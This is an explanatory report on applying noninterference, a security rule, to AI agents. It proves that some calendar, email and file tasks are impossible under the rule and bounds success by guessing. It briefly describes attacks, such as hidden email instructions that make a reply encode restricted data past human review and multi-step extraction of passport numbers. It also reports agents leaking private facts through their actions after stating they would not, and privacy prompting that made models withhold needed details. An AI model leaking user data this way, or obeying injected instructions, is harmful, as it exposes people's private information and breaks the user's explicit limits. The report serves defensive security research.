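# Agent tasks that strict noninterference makes impossible

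## What does noninterference forbid an agent to do?

Noninterference is a computer security rule that changing only a system's private data must never change anything an outsider can observe. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the rule, and it became a formal basis for military systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy. Security researchers now study it for AI agents, which read a person's mail, files and calendar and then act on that person's behalf. An assistant that arranges a meeting breaks the rule, because it has to propose a time when its user is free, and that proposal depends on a private calendar. Plenty of other ordinary office work also makes what outsiders see depend on private data.

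### The agent loop and its observers

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives it descriptions of tools (functions that read email, search the web or send a message) and runs it in a loop. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop as follows. The model receives the conversation so far and produces either a reply in ordinary language or a request to call one tool with particular arguments. If the model requests a call, the surrounding software makes it, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a reply. The planner is the part of the agent that decides what to do at each step.

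Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague a summary of three recent emails. The agent calls one tool to read the emails, which brings private text into the conversation, and another to send the message, which shows the colleague something derived from that text. The user reads the agent's final reply and is normally entitled to everything in it, while the colleague sees only the message. Costa and colleagues assume that an adversary cannot watch the exchanges with the model but may be able to observe tool calls, their arguments and their effects. Even a web search can have a visible effect, because it shows up in some website's visitor statistics.

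A public action is a tool call or message that someone not cleared for the private data can observe, whether they see that it happened, its arguments or its effects. An action is public relative to a particular observer, so a direct message to an uncleared colleague is public with respect to that colleague even if nobody else reads it.

### The rule itself

Fix an observer. Private data is the data this observer may not learn, and public data is the data the observer may learn; the literature calls them "high" and "low". Two starting situations are low-equivalent when they differ only in private data: the same request and the same web pages, say, but a different inbox. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ for this relation, and Pub(d) for everything the observer sees when the agent starts from situation d. Noninterference is the condition

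**for all d₁ and d₂: if d₁ ≈ d₂, then Pub(d₁) = Pub(d₂).**

*Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) gives the condition in this form for computer programs. The condition must hold for all pairs of low-equivalent situations, so a single pair with different public behavior violates it. The proof that some tasks are impossible under the condition needs only one such pair.

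Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 definition concerned users and commands. For any history of commands, deleting those the private group issued and running the rest must leave the other users' outputs unchanged. In one of their examples, the private group can create, change and delete a certain file that did not exist at the start. If these abilities are not to interfere with an outside user, the system must keep reporting to that user that the file does not exist, whatever the group has done. Complying with the rule can therefore require the system to give a false answer.

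Noninterference allows an agent to read private data, compute with it, store it and report on it to a user who is cleared for it. For example, an agent may read an entire inbox and then post the weather forecast to a public channel, provided it would have posted the same forecast whatever the inbox contained.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same situation can lead to different messages. For a randomized system, noninterference must therefore require that low-equivalent situations give the same probability distribution over public behavior. In *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, Smith retells an example of John McLean's that shows why comparing the sets of possible outputs is not enough. One process writes a secret number between 1 and 100 to a public variable, another writes a random number from the same range to the same variable, and a coin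 flip decides which goes first. The final value can be any number in the range, whatever the secret is. But it is the secret with probability 101/200 and each other number with probability 1/200, so an observer who sees 37 has good reason to guess that the secret is 37.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Private data can reach an observer in two ways. In an explicit flow, the program copies it into an output:

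```
salary = read_file("payroll")
send(outsider, salary)
```

In an implicit flow, private data decides which output or action occurs:

```
salary = read_file("payroll")
if salary > 100000: send(outsider, "Good morning")
```

The greeting contains no payroll data, so a filter that searches outgoing messages for confidential figures would let it pass. But a recipient who knows the program learns from the greeting that the salary is above 100,000. If no message arrives, the recipient learns that the salary is not above that amount, so the absence of a message also counts as public behavior here.

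Silence also makes implicit flows hard to police at run time. When the program skips the message, it leaks information but leaves no outgoing data to inspect. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude more generally that confidentiality is a property of the whole set of runs a program could make, so inspecting a single run cannot establish it.

Agents produce implicit flows readily. In *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), browser agents learned a private fact about their user on one website and then carried out a task on another. The user had told them not to reveal personal details to any site. In one case, the agent reads that its user holds a post in a trade union and later registers the user for a community event, where it can sign up through the union or continue without an organization. Clicking the union's option records the affiliation in the event site's access log. Over 7,630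 such sessions with six models, agents chose the option that matched the private fact 61.1% of the time. They chose the same option in 1.2% of sessions when the private fact was different. This comes close to a direct test of the formula above, since it changes the private fact while holding the page and task fixed and checks whether the click changes.

Instructions did little to prevent leaks. In 18.1% of sessions, the agent wrote in its notes before reaching the second site that it would not share what it had learned, but it still revealed the fact in 56.7% of those sessions. The leaks were avoidable because Shahriar and colleagues built every task so that a neutral option also completed it. They are therefore evidence that agents let private data steer public actions, at least on simple, synthetic websites, but they are not evidence about tasks where a correct result requires private data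 to do so.

An agent can also violate noninterference by refusing to answer. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 adversarial trials in which a protected value was already in the model's context. The value leaked into the final answer in 52 of them, and 27 of those answers were refusals that quoted the value. Quoting the value is an explicit flow, but a refusal can leak information without quoting anything. If an agent declines to discuss a company's plans only when the files mention a merger, an outsider who knows this can infer from a refusal that the files mention one.

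The order of tool calls matters for the same reason. An agent that looks up three suppliers on their public websites, starting with the one its user privately prefers, reveals that preference to anyone who can see the sequence. Costa and colleagues accept leaks of this kind because they judge noninterference too restrictive to be practical. Their system enforces explicit secrecy, a weaker rule that forbids the first program above but allows the second.

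Timing can also leak secrets, and this channel is hard to close. Smith describes a program that appears to do the same amount of work whatever its secret is, but on one machine it took twice as long when the secret was zero because of how the processor cached memory. Nobody can rule out every physical trace, and Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that a system protects confidentiality only relative to a model of what attackers can observe. A claim that an agent satisfies noninterference is therefore incomplete without a list of what the observer can see. That list certainly includes message contents, and perhaps also the number of calls, their order and the delay before a reply.

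### Labels, joins and label creep

Noninterference is defined by comparing two runs, but an agent has only the run it is in, so the usual substitute is information flow control (IFC). The system attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the labels through the computation, and checks them before any data leaves the system.

The simplest scheme has two labels, private and public, and anything computed from both kinds of data is private. An operation called the join combines the labels of the inputs into the least restrictive label that respects them all. A readers label is finer because it lists the people allowed to read the data, and the join intersects these lists. In an example from Costa and colleagues, A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another. A text that draws on both carries the label {B, C}, so the agent may send it to B but not to A, even though A may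 read all of the first document. Integrity labels, which record how far data can be trusted, work the same way and serve mainly to stop hostile text from steering the agent.

Labels can also track implicit flows. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that write out a plan before acting, keeps an extra label for the data that the current step's execution depends on, and joins it to the step's other labels. In the second payroll program, the step that sends "Good morning" would take on the payroll file's label, because that file determines whether the message is sent.

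Joins can make labels more restrictive but never less. After an agent reads restricted data, restrictive labels therefore spread to everything it does, a problem called label creep. Sabelfeld and Myers described it in 2003 as a reason run-time labeling had proved too restrictive for general use, and the basic agent loop makes it worse. The loop adds every tool result to the conversation, the model reads the whole conversation at each turn, and it is difficult to tell which parts influenced what it wrote. One confidential file therefore restricts everything the agent writes afterwards, unless the system hides the tool result from the model.

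Simulations suggest that better engineering can reduce label creep but not eliminate it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents working through tasks of 20 tool calls and measured the share of calls that introduced a high-sensitivity label or ran under one. In their baseline layout, agents pass results directly to whichever agents need them. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points over the baseline, and arranging the agents in a ring raised it by about 3. Dividing the work among more agents reduced the spread, but no layout, including the baseline, prevented it completely. The simulations involved no language model and measured the spread of labels, which is only a proxy for failed tasks.

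Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced a call and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the label creep this way in an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B, with an episode miss rate of 3.9%.

Such gains come from avoiding false alarms, where a label blocks an action that the private data did not affect. Labels raise many of these. Sabelfeld and Myers mention a program that sets a public variable according to a private one and then overwrites the public variable. Its final output reveals nothing about the private variable, so the program satisfies noninterference, but a typical label checker rejects it. Similarly, Costa and colleagues remark that enforcing noninterference on an agent would essentially mean banning any call that may write public data after a call that may have read private data. That rule describes a cautious monitor, but noninterference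 itself is more lenient, as the weather forecast example shows. For the meeting assistant, the alarm is correct because the private calendar does determine the proposed time, and even a perfectly precise label would record that dependence.

### Passwords and salaries

Login programs had this problem before agents did. A login program compares what someone types with a stored password and answers yes or no. If only the stored password changes, the answer to the same typed word can change, so the program violates noninterference. A compliant version would have to admit everyone or turn everyone away. Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* that even a failed attempt leaks information, since the attacker learns that the guess was wrong. With a four-digit PIN, 9,999 of the 10,000 possibilities remain.

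Sabelfeld and Sands also give the example of a statistician who needs the average of a set of secret salaries. Salaries of 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 average 50,000. If the last rises to 90,000, the published average becomes 60,000, so the public output depends on private data, which noninterference forbids. An average that stayed the same whatever people earned would comply but be useless. Smith makes the same observation about census results.

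These programs reveal very different amounts. A wrong guess at a long password reveals almost nothing, while the average salary in an office of two lets each employee work out what the other earns. But in both cases the release is the purpose of the program, and Sabelfeld and Sands say that some systems would be of no practical use if they could not leak secrets. Such an exception is called declassification, a deliberate, authorized release of information derived from private data to people not otherwise cleared for it.

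## Which tasks become impossible, and how can that be proved?

The login program and the salary average both break noninterference because their correct output has to change when the private data changes. Testing any agent task for this property requires a definition of doing the task correctly. Costa and colleagues give one in the paper that presents their agent system, FIDES. They were comparing planners, some of which hide data from the language model, and needed to say which tasks each planner can carry out.

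### Tasks and planners

In their model, a task consists of the user's request, a list of tools and a set D of situations the agent might start from. Each situation d is a complete state of the data that the tools can read and change, such as a particular inbox and calendar. The task specifies which action traces solve it in each d. An action trace is the sequence of tool calls an agent makes, with their arguments, followed by its final reply to the user. The trace excludes queries to the language model, so an agent can make as many as it needs.

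Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of calls and a single reply solve it in every situation in D. All other tasks are data dependent. Suppose a user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar event. A correct trace includes the call that creates the event if an email asks for a meeting, but stops after the emails are read if none does. No single trace is correct in both cases, so the task is data dependent.

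A planner realizes a task under a given language model if, for every d in D, the trace it produces from d solves the task in d. A planner that handles 999 inboxes correctly but fails on the thousandth therefore does not realize the task.

### Adapting the definitions to confidentiality

Data independence concerns what the planner has to know and noninterference concerns what outsiders can see, so a task can satisfy either without the other. For example, a user might ask an agent to send the three latest emails to a colleague. A planner of the kind Costa and colleagues describe stores the emails under a variable name and writes that name where the message text should go. Its calls to read and send the emails are then the same for every inbox, so Costa and colleagues class the task as data independent. But the software replaces the name with the emails before it makes the send call, so different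 inboxes lead to different messages. If the colleague is not cleared to read the emails, the agent has violated noninterference.

Conversely, a correct agent can comply with noninterference on some data-dependent tasks. When a user asks how many unread messages there are, for example, the correct reply depends on the inbox, but only the user sees the reply.

A test for confidentiality must therefore look only at the public part of each trace, with arguments as the outsider receives them. Write Acc(d) for the set of public behaviors that are acceptable in situation d. A public behavior b belongs to Acc(d) if some trace that solves the task in d looks like b to the observer. The test must also compare only low-equivalent situations, because public data may properly affect public actions: an agent that posts weather forecasts should post different ones on different days. So divide D into groups,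 each containing all the situations that are low-equivalent to one another. The condition is

**for every group C, there is a public behavior b that belongs to Acc(d) for all d in C.**

Costa and colleagues do not state this condition, which is adapted from their definitions. The condition and the proofs and success rates derived from it are original to this report.

### The proof

A task that fails the condition is impossible for any deterministic agent that satisfies noninterference. The argument takes four steps.

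1. Take a deterministic, noninterfering agent and any group C of low-equivalent situations. By noninterference, the observer sees the same public behavior from every situation in C. Call it b.
2. If the agent succeeds in a situation d, its trace is one of those that solve the task in d. The public part of that trace is b, so b belongs to Acc(d).
3. If the agent succeeds in every situation in C, then b belongs to Acc(d) for every d in C.
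4. So if some group has no public behavior that is acceptable throughout, the agent must fail in at least one situation in that group, and it does not realize the task.

A closely related argument appears in the theory of distributed systems. Finkbeiner, Metzger and Moses (2022), in *Information Flow Guided Synthesis (Full Version)*, consider two processes joined by a channel. Only the first can read an input bit. The second must eventually switch its output on if the bit starts as true, and keep it off forever if the bit starts as false. If the second process receives the same signals in both cases, it behaves the same way in both and gets one wrong. Finkbeiner et al. prove that whenever no single output is correct in both of two situations, a correct system must deliver different signals to the process responsible for the output.

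Their setting requires this difference but leaves open how the first process produces it. The process could copy the bit to the channel, send the opposite value or encode the bit in the length of a delay. The impossibility result still holds for an agent with the same freedom, because however the agent words, encodes or times its message, a correct message has to differ somewhere the observer can see, and noninterference forbids any such difference.

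Finkbeiner and colleagues compare situations two at a time. The easiest way to show that an agent task is impossible is to find two situations with no acceptable behavior in common. But some tasks are impossible even though every pair of situations has an acceptable behavior in common. Suppose a calendar has three slots, exactly one of them is busy, and the agent must tell an outsider a free one. Any two of the three possible calendars have a free slot in common, but no slot is free in all three, so a deterministic noninterfering agent fails on one of them.

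### When the condition is met

The converse holds under some assumptions. If every group has a public behavior that is acceptable throughout the group, a noninterfering agent can do the task in two parts. One part sees only public data, selects such a behavior and carries it out. The other reads the private data, does whatever else the task requires where the observer can't see it, and replies to the user.

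Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, built this arrangement for ordinary programs by running a program once for each security level. With two levels, the public copy receives a default value in place of every private input, and only this copy may produce public output. The private copy receives the real inputs and produces the private output. Every program run this way satisfies noninterference, because the public copy never receives the private inputs. They also prove that if a program already satisfied a strict form of noninterference, one that also covers whether the program finishes, the method doesn't change its inputs or outputs on any run that finishes.

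For the meeting assistant, the method would give the public copy a blank calendar, so that copy might propose a time when the user is busy. The assistant would satisfy noninterference but would no longer do its job reliably.

The two-part construction depends on several assumptions. The public part must be able to find an acceptable behavior from public data, which may be hard even when one exists. Reading private data must have no effect that the observer can see, and the private steps must fit around the public ones without changing them. Outsiders who answer the agent must base their answers only on what they have seen. If the observer can measure time, the public part must never wait for the private part. Devriese and Piessens impose this condition on how their copies are scheduled, and their proofs also assume a deterministic language.

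In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a similar approach for AI agents, in which the agent writes each disclosure using only the data it is authorized to use for that purpose. They note that this requires an extra execution and loses whatever usefulness the withheld data would have added. For the meeting assistant under strict noninterference, the withheld data determines the correct answer.

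### Can an agent succeed by luck?

The four-step proof covers deterministic agents. A randomized agent only has to keep its distribution over public behavior the same when the private data changes. Pandey and colleagues point out that requiring every pair of runs to look alike would be too strict, because it would forbid a coin flip that has nothing to do with the private data.

Such an agent can guess, and its success rate has a limit. Take k low-equivalent situations d₁, …, dₖ and suppose that no public behavior is acceptable in more than one of them. Let μ be the agent's distribution over public behavior, which is the same in all k situations. In situation dᵢ the agent succeeds with probability at most μ(Acc(dᵢ)), the probability that its public behavior is acceptable there. (It may still get a private part of the task wrong.) Because the k sets do not overlap,

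**μ(Acc(d₁)) + … + μ(Acc(dₖ)) ≤ 1,**

so at least one of these probabilities is 1/k or less. In the worst of the k situations, the agent therefore succeeds with probability at most 1/k.

A similar count gives a bound when the sets overlap. If each public behavior is acceptable in at most m of the k situations, the success rates across the k situations sum to at most m, so the worst-case rate is at most m/k. In the calendar with one busy slot out of three, each slot is free in two of the three cases. An agent that names a slot at random picks a free one two times in three, whichever slot is busy, and no noninterfering agent can guarantee a higher rate.

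*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for writing agents. A computer-checked proof shows that every program in the language's core satisfies a probabilistic form of noninterference, including agents that ask a model for code and then run it. The guarantee does not cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes, but an agent that must always reply reveals nothing this way. The 1/k bound therefore applies to every program in the core language that always replies.

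Relaxing the rule slightly does not help much either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, write down a version for agents that use tools, in which changing a secret may shift the distribution of everything leaving the agent by at most δ. They use it as a yardstick and do not claim that their own system meets it. Measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of outcomes. In the argument above, take d₁ as the reference. Each of the other k − 1 success probabilities can then exceed its earlier limit by at most δ, so the sum is at most 1 + (k − 1)δ. The worst-case success rate is at most

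**1/k + δ(k − 1)/k.**

This reaches 100% only when δ = 1, which permits the agent to behave completely differently for different secrets.

Researchers use the same kind of counting, known as a packing argument, in differential privacy, which requires that changing one person's record multiply the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε. *Private Hypothesis Selection* (2019) applies the argument to non-overlapping sets of correct answers to show how much data a private algorithm needs. With k such sets, and datasets that differ in at most n records, the worst-case success rate is at most e^(εn)/k. When ε = 0, the data can have no effect on the output, and the bound becomes 1/k.

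### An example with eight slots

In one example, a calendar has eight slots, numbered 1 to 8, each free with probability 1/2 independently of the others. An outsider proposes slots 2, 5 and 7. A correct reply is any one of these that is free, or "none" if all three are busy. The outsider may see the reply but not the calendar, so all 256 possible calendars are low-equivalent.

The task is impossible under noninterference. If only slot 2 of the three is free, the only correct reply is "2", and if only slot 5 is free, it is "5". A deterministic agent that gives the same reply in both cases gets at least one of them wrong.

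If the agent may reply at random, noninterference requires that its distribution over replies not depend on the calendar. Each of the replies "2", "5" and "7" is correct on 128 of the 256 calendars, or 50%, and "None" is correct on 32, or 12.5%. The agent's success rate over all calendars is a weighted average of these figures, so no noninterfering agent can average more than 50%.

The worst case can be bounded with four calendars in which, of slots 2, 5 and 7, only slot 2 is free, only slot 5 is free, only slot 7 is free, and none is free. Each calendar has a single correct reply, different from the other three, so the bound with k = 4 gives a worst-case success rate of at most 25%. An agent that picks one of the four replies at random reaches this rate, because at least one of them is correct for any calendar.

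| How the agent chooses its reply | Average success | Success on the worst calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Always "2" | 50% | 0% |
| Always "none" | 12.5% | 0% |
| Random choice of "2", "5" or "7" | 50% | 0% |
| Random choice of all four replies | 40.6% | 25% |
| Reads the calendar and answers correctly | 100% | 100% |

Only the last agent violates noninterference.

A small tolerance barely changes these figures. With δ = 0.05, the worst-case limit rises from 25% to 28.75%. An agent would need δ of at least 0.93 to be right 95% of the time on every calendar.

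### Why a better model cannot help

None of these proofs assumes a limit on the agent's capability. To separate a planner's limits from those of its language model, Costa and colleagues sometimes ask only whether the planner could carry out a task with some possible model. They imagine an oracle that always chooses the best tool call. The impossibility result applies to this oracle too. Even if the oracle knows that slot 5 is free, its reply must follow the same distribution as it would if slot 5 were busy.

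A better model can make better guesses from public information. Suppose the user's published working hours make it 90% likely that slot 2 is free. An agent that always answers "2" is then right 90% of the time without using the private calendar. But it is still wrong whenever slot 2 is busy. As long as the four calendars above remain possible, no noninterfering agent can guarantee more than a 25% chance of being right.

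Benchmark scores need careful reading because Costa and colleagues found that planners without access to the relevant data still passed some tasks that depended on it, partly by guessing. A fairer test would keep the request fixed, change the private data, and check whether the agent is still right.

Moon, Nam and colleagues (2026) give a different impossibility result in *TRAP*, and theirs does concern language models themselves. Their agents must pass private details such as passport numbers to a tool while refusing to reveal them to anyone who asks. If every step of an attack has at least a fixed probability ε > 0 of triggering a leak, then the probability of a leak after N steps is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which approaches 1 as the attack gets longer. They argue that instructions and training can lower ε but never bring it to zero, because these models give every word fragment some chance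 of appearing. That guarantees only that the probability of a leak at each step is above zero, so the fixed minimum is a further assumption.

Their remedy replaces private details with placeholder keys, which the tool turns back into real values after the model calls it. When the researchers masked exactly the right parts of each document, at least 90% of attempts to extract a private detail failed for every model tested. The method works because a model can book a flight without knowing the passport number. It doesn't help the meeting assistant, because noninterference applies to the whole agent, including its tools. If a tool outside the model looks up the calendar and fills in the slot, the outsider's message still depends on the calendar.

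### What counts as correct

An agent that never contacts outsiders trivially satisfies noninterference, so the conflict appears only once someone specifies what the agent must achieve. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) makes the same point about rules that compare several runs of a system, which are often simple by themselves and become hard to satisfy only when combined with a description of what the system should do.

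A small change to that description can make an impossible task possible. Suppose the user always keeps slot 5 free, and the agent's public instructions say so. D then contains only calendars in which slot 5 is free, so an agent that always replies "5" never fails. The task also becomes possible if the user accepts "none" as a polite refusal on any calendar, or accepts an answer saying that a reply will follow later. Whoever sets the task has to decide whether these answers are acceptable.

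For the eight-slot example, anyone can check the condition by hand, since there are only eight combinations of free and busy among the proposed slots and four possible replies. No procedure works for every specification. *Synthesizing Reactive Systems from Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) shows that constructing a system automatically from requirements that include rules such as noninterference is undecidable for the full logic used in the paper, but decidable for some restricted forms. For office tasks, a more immediate problem is that users rarely spell out which replies they would accept.

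The result also depends on which situations count as low-equivalent. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal whether a slot is free but not why another slot is busy. Their rule requires the assistant to behave alike only on calendars with the same free slots. Any slot free on one of those calendars is free on all of them, so the condition holds and the task is possible. Strict noninterference would also require the assistant to behave alike on calendars with different free slots, and no agent can do that and always propose a free slot. Pandey and colleagues' example of a violation of their rule is an assistant that offers slot 10 when a busy block is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it is a confidential interview, though both slots are free either way. The task doesn't require that difference, and they found no such leak in 80 episodes with Claude Sonnet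 4.6, which puts the rate for that model and task below 3.7% with 95% confidence.

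## Where does the conflict arise in calendars, email and shared files?

A task conflicts with noninterference when several situations look alike to an outsider but no public behavior is correct in all of them. One can test an office task for this conflict by choosing an outsider, changing one private fact, and comparing the behaviors that would be correct before and after the change.

Private data can affect the text and other arguments of an agent's public action. It can also affect whether the agent takes a public action, which kind it takes, and who receives it. Noninterference forbids both kinds of dependence.

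### Meeting invitations

Suppose an organizer invites the user to a meeting at 3 p.m. on Thursday, and the user wants to accept if that hour is free and decline if it is not. The calendar is private, and the organizer sees the response. A noninterfering agent must respond the same way whether or not the hour is free, so it can't do the task reliably.

According to the developer guide from CalConnect, an industry consortium for calendar standards, accepting and declining an invitation use the same kind of reply with a different status. The calendar therefore determines only the content of the reply. Proposing another time takes a different kind of message, a counter-proposal. If the agent should accept when the user is free and propose another time otherwise, the calendar determines both which kind of message it sends and any time it proposes.

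The line between saying and doing depends partly on how a developer designs the tools. An agent with separate "accept" and "decline" tools would give the same answer by choosing a tool, and the organizer would learn just as much.

Replies can also depend on more of the calendar than the task requires. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that knows why its user is unavailable and a coordinator that needs only one feasible time. An ordinary workflow may send the coordinator the user's full pattern of availability. Deleting words such as "medical" may not hide the reason, because the pattern can still suggest it. For example, an absence at the same hour every week might point to regular treatment.

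### Confidential email

A reply to a confidential email need not reveal anything new to the sender, who already knows what the email says. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its authorized readers. Conflicts arise when a correct reply depends on information outside the email.

Suppose a supplier asks whether the user's company will renew a contract, and the user tells the agent to answer from confidential board minutes. The content of the reply the supplier sees then depends on the minutes, because a decision to renew calls for a different answer from a decision to cancel.

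An agent can disclose private information through its decision to reply. Suppose a user tells the agent to answer recruiters with "Please tell me more" while the user is looking for a job, and to ignore them otherwise. The reply's text is always the same, so the private data determines only whether the agent replies. But a recruiter who receives the reply can infer that the user is looking, and one who knows the rule can infer from silence that the user isn't.

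Automatic email replies raised this problem long before AI agents. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, warns that outsiders can use them to find out whether an address is valid and how recently its owner has used the mailbox. His example is a vacation program that answers mail while its user is busy or away. The program doesn't reply to messages that look like spam, for instance, or to senders it has answered in the past seven days. A sender could work out most of these exceptions from the message and any earlier replies, so they reveal little. But any reply reveals that the user is busy or away, which the sender may not have known.

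Other email tasks combine the two kinds of dependence. If a user asks an agent to forward any message about a tax audit to an outside accountant, the accountant learns from a forwarded message both that such an email exists and what it says.

### Summaries of shared files

When an agent summarizes files for other people, the private data is whatever a given recipient is not allowed to read. The agent's output usually depends on that data through the content of the summary. In one test case from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), an agent reads an overview cleared for partners and then a confidential quarterly report. The user next asks it to send an outside partner a summary of both.

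Reading the two files discloses nothing to the partner. But an accurate combined summary would have to change if the report showed a loss instead of a profit, so the agent can't complete the task without private data reaching the partner. A summary of the overview alone would comply with noninterference, but the user asked for both files.

In another case from the same paper, a user asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with someone called David Liu. The folder holds three files with innocuous titles, and the model shares them all. One contains pay guidance that the human resources department put in the folder temporarily and that only that department and management may read.

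This task is impossible if the user means every file in the folder by "everything", because the agent would have to send Liu the pay guidance. If the user means every file that Liu may read, the agent can send the other two regardless of what the third contains. If the third file's existence is also private, the agent should not mention that it held a file back.

In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) consider an assistant that searches company documents to help Alice answer an email from Bob. If it searches everything Alice may read, it can retrieve documents that Bob may not. Under the strict rule they propose, the assistant may use only content that all the intended recipients are allowed to read. This keeps the contents of restricted documents from affecting the draft, but the assistant then can't answer a question whose correct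 answer appears only in those documents.

Having a person check the draft is a weaker safeguard. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which Bob hides instructions in his email and decodes restricted data from the wording of the reply. They report that it can succeed even when people review both Bob's email and the assistant's output.

### Searches and forms

A web search sends its query to an outside service. If a user asks an agent to look up treatments for a condition named in a private medical record, the query has to change with the diagnosis. The agent's choice of websites can also reveal private information. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes earlier research that inferred such information from the sequence of sites an agent visited.

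A single form can mix necessary and unnecessary disclosures. In an example from Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, an assistant booking a medical appointment should give the patient's name and relevant history but leave out unneeded details of insurance coverage. The contents of the form should therefore depend on the patient's relevant history but not on those insurance details.

Models can disclose too much or too little. Microsoft's researchers prompted several models to reason about which details a task required before responding. For the small model Mistral-7B, the leakage rate fell from 47.9% to 28.8%, but the helpfulness score also fell, from 1.78 to 1.17 out of 3. The researchers found that the prompting sometimes made models withhold information that the task needed.

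### A two-by-two classification

The table sorts these cases by what correct behavior requires. It assumes that the outsider is not cleared for the private data.

| | Private data does not determine what is done | Private data determines what is done |
|---|---|---|
| Private data does not determine what is said | Posting a weather forecast after reading an inbox | Sending a recruiter a fixed reply only while the user is looking for a job; sending a fixed vacation reply only while the user is away |
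| Private data determines what is said | Accepting or declining with a standard calendar reply; answering a supplier from board minutes; summarizing a confidential report for a partner; giving a medical history on a form | Accepting a meeting when free and proposing another time when busy; forwarding any email about an audit to an outside accountant |

Only the task in the top left cell is possible under strict noninterference. The task in the top right cell is the hardest for a filter on outgoing text, because the text contains nothing private. This matters in practice because research cited by Shahriar and colleagues found that web agents overshare about five times as much through their actions as through the text they type.

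An agent can leak information even when its task is not in one of the impossible cells. In Shahriar and colleagues' trade union example, agents that had read the user's affiliation chose the matching registration route in 90.3% of sessions. A neutral route was also available, so the task belongs in the top left cell, and the leak came from the agents' poor choice of route.

### Alex, Priya and Marco

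Labels can prohibit an action even when the task is possible. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of a user, Alex, who asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious but not authorized to learn the figures early. An agent working without supervision might include the figures in its reply to Marco.

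The readers label on Priya's email is {Alex, Priya}, and the one on Marco's is {Alex, Marco}. After the agent has read both, anything it writes carries the intersection:

**{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.**

Marco is not in this set, so the agent is not allowed to send him the response on its own. Depending on how the developer configured it, the system either blocks the message or asks Alex to review it.

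Microsoft also considers the case where Priya had copied Marco on her email. The label on Priya's email would then be {Alex, Priya, Marco}, and its intersection with the label on Marco's email would be {Alex, Marco}. The agent could answer Marco without asking, because he could already read everything that went into the answer.

In the original example, the label {Alex} excludes Priya as well. The agent can't answer Priya on its own either, even to thank her for the preview, because it has read an email from Marco that she may not see. It could have sent Marco a reply if it had written it before opening Priya's email, because the reply would then have carried the label {Alex, Marco}.

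Whether the agent has to reveal anything about the sales figures to Marco depends on what Alex wants it to tell him. If Marco asks for the figures and Alex wants to keep them confidential, the agent can reply that it can't discuss them before publication. That reply is correct whatever the figures are, so it satisfies noninterference, but the label check still blocks it. If Alex wants Marco to know whether sales beat the forecast, the reply has to depend on the figures. The label check can't distinguish the harmless refusal from the disclosure because both are labeled {Alex}.

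### Tasks that only look impossible

Many tasks use private data heavily without conflicting with noninterference. The simplest are those whose results only the data's owner sees, such as a summary of the owner's inbox. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential and check their policies only before tool calls.

This works only if nobody else can see the result or the steps that led to it. Xu and colleagues point out that messages between agents, tool arguments, logs and stored memory can expose private facts that are absent from the final output. A summary meant only for Alex becomes a public action if the agent also writes it to a log that Marco can read.

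Other tasks send private data to people or services that already have permission to receive it. Costa and colleagues' confidentiality policy allows a tool call to send information through a channel if everyone who can read the channel may also read the information. Microsoft's example passes this test in the version where Priya copies Marco in. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that needs a secret access key to upload a program to a server. Using the key there is legitimate because the server is its intended recipient, but sending it anywhere else would be a leak.

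An agent may also read private data that its task doesn't require, and label creep can then block a harmless message. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, a user named the Slack channel to use, but the agent still requested a list of all the channels. The list lowered the conversation's trust label, and the task failed. That label concerned integrity, but reading a confidential file unnecessarily can restrict an agent's later messages in the same way.

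### Telling a needed flow from a false block

A label check may stop an action for any of three reasons. The task may require private data to affect what the outsider sees. The agent may have let the data affect its public behavior when the task did not require it. Or the data may have had no effect, and the label was too broad. Two checks distinguish these cases.

1. Examine the task before running the agent. Hold the public data fixed, change the private data, and write down every public behavior that would be correct in each situation. If no behavior is correct throughout, the task needs the flow.
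2. If such a behavior exists, run the agent many times in each situation and compare what the outsider would see. A difference in the distribution of public behavior means that the agent is leaking unnecessarily. If the distributions match and the label check still stops the action, it is a false block.

The second check can find a leak, but a finite number of matching runs can't rule one out. In the first check, changing one private item at a time helps show which parts of a disclosure are necessary, as with the history and insurance details on the medical form.

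Whether an item appears to matter can depend on the starting situation, however. Suppose an organizer offers Tuesday or Thursday and the user is free on both days. Thursday is a correct answer both before and after Tuesday is marked busy, so Tuesday's status appears irrelevant. But if the user was free only on Tuesday, the same change removes the only available day. A fair check therefore varies each item from several starting points.

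A record of a single run can't replace these comparisons. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor detects no violations of their disclosure rule if it examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm.

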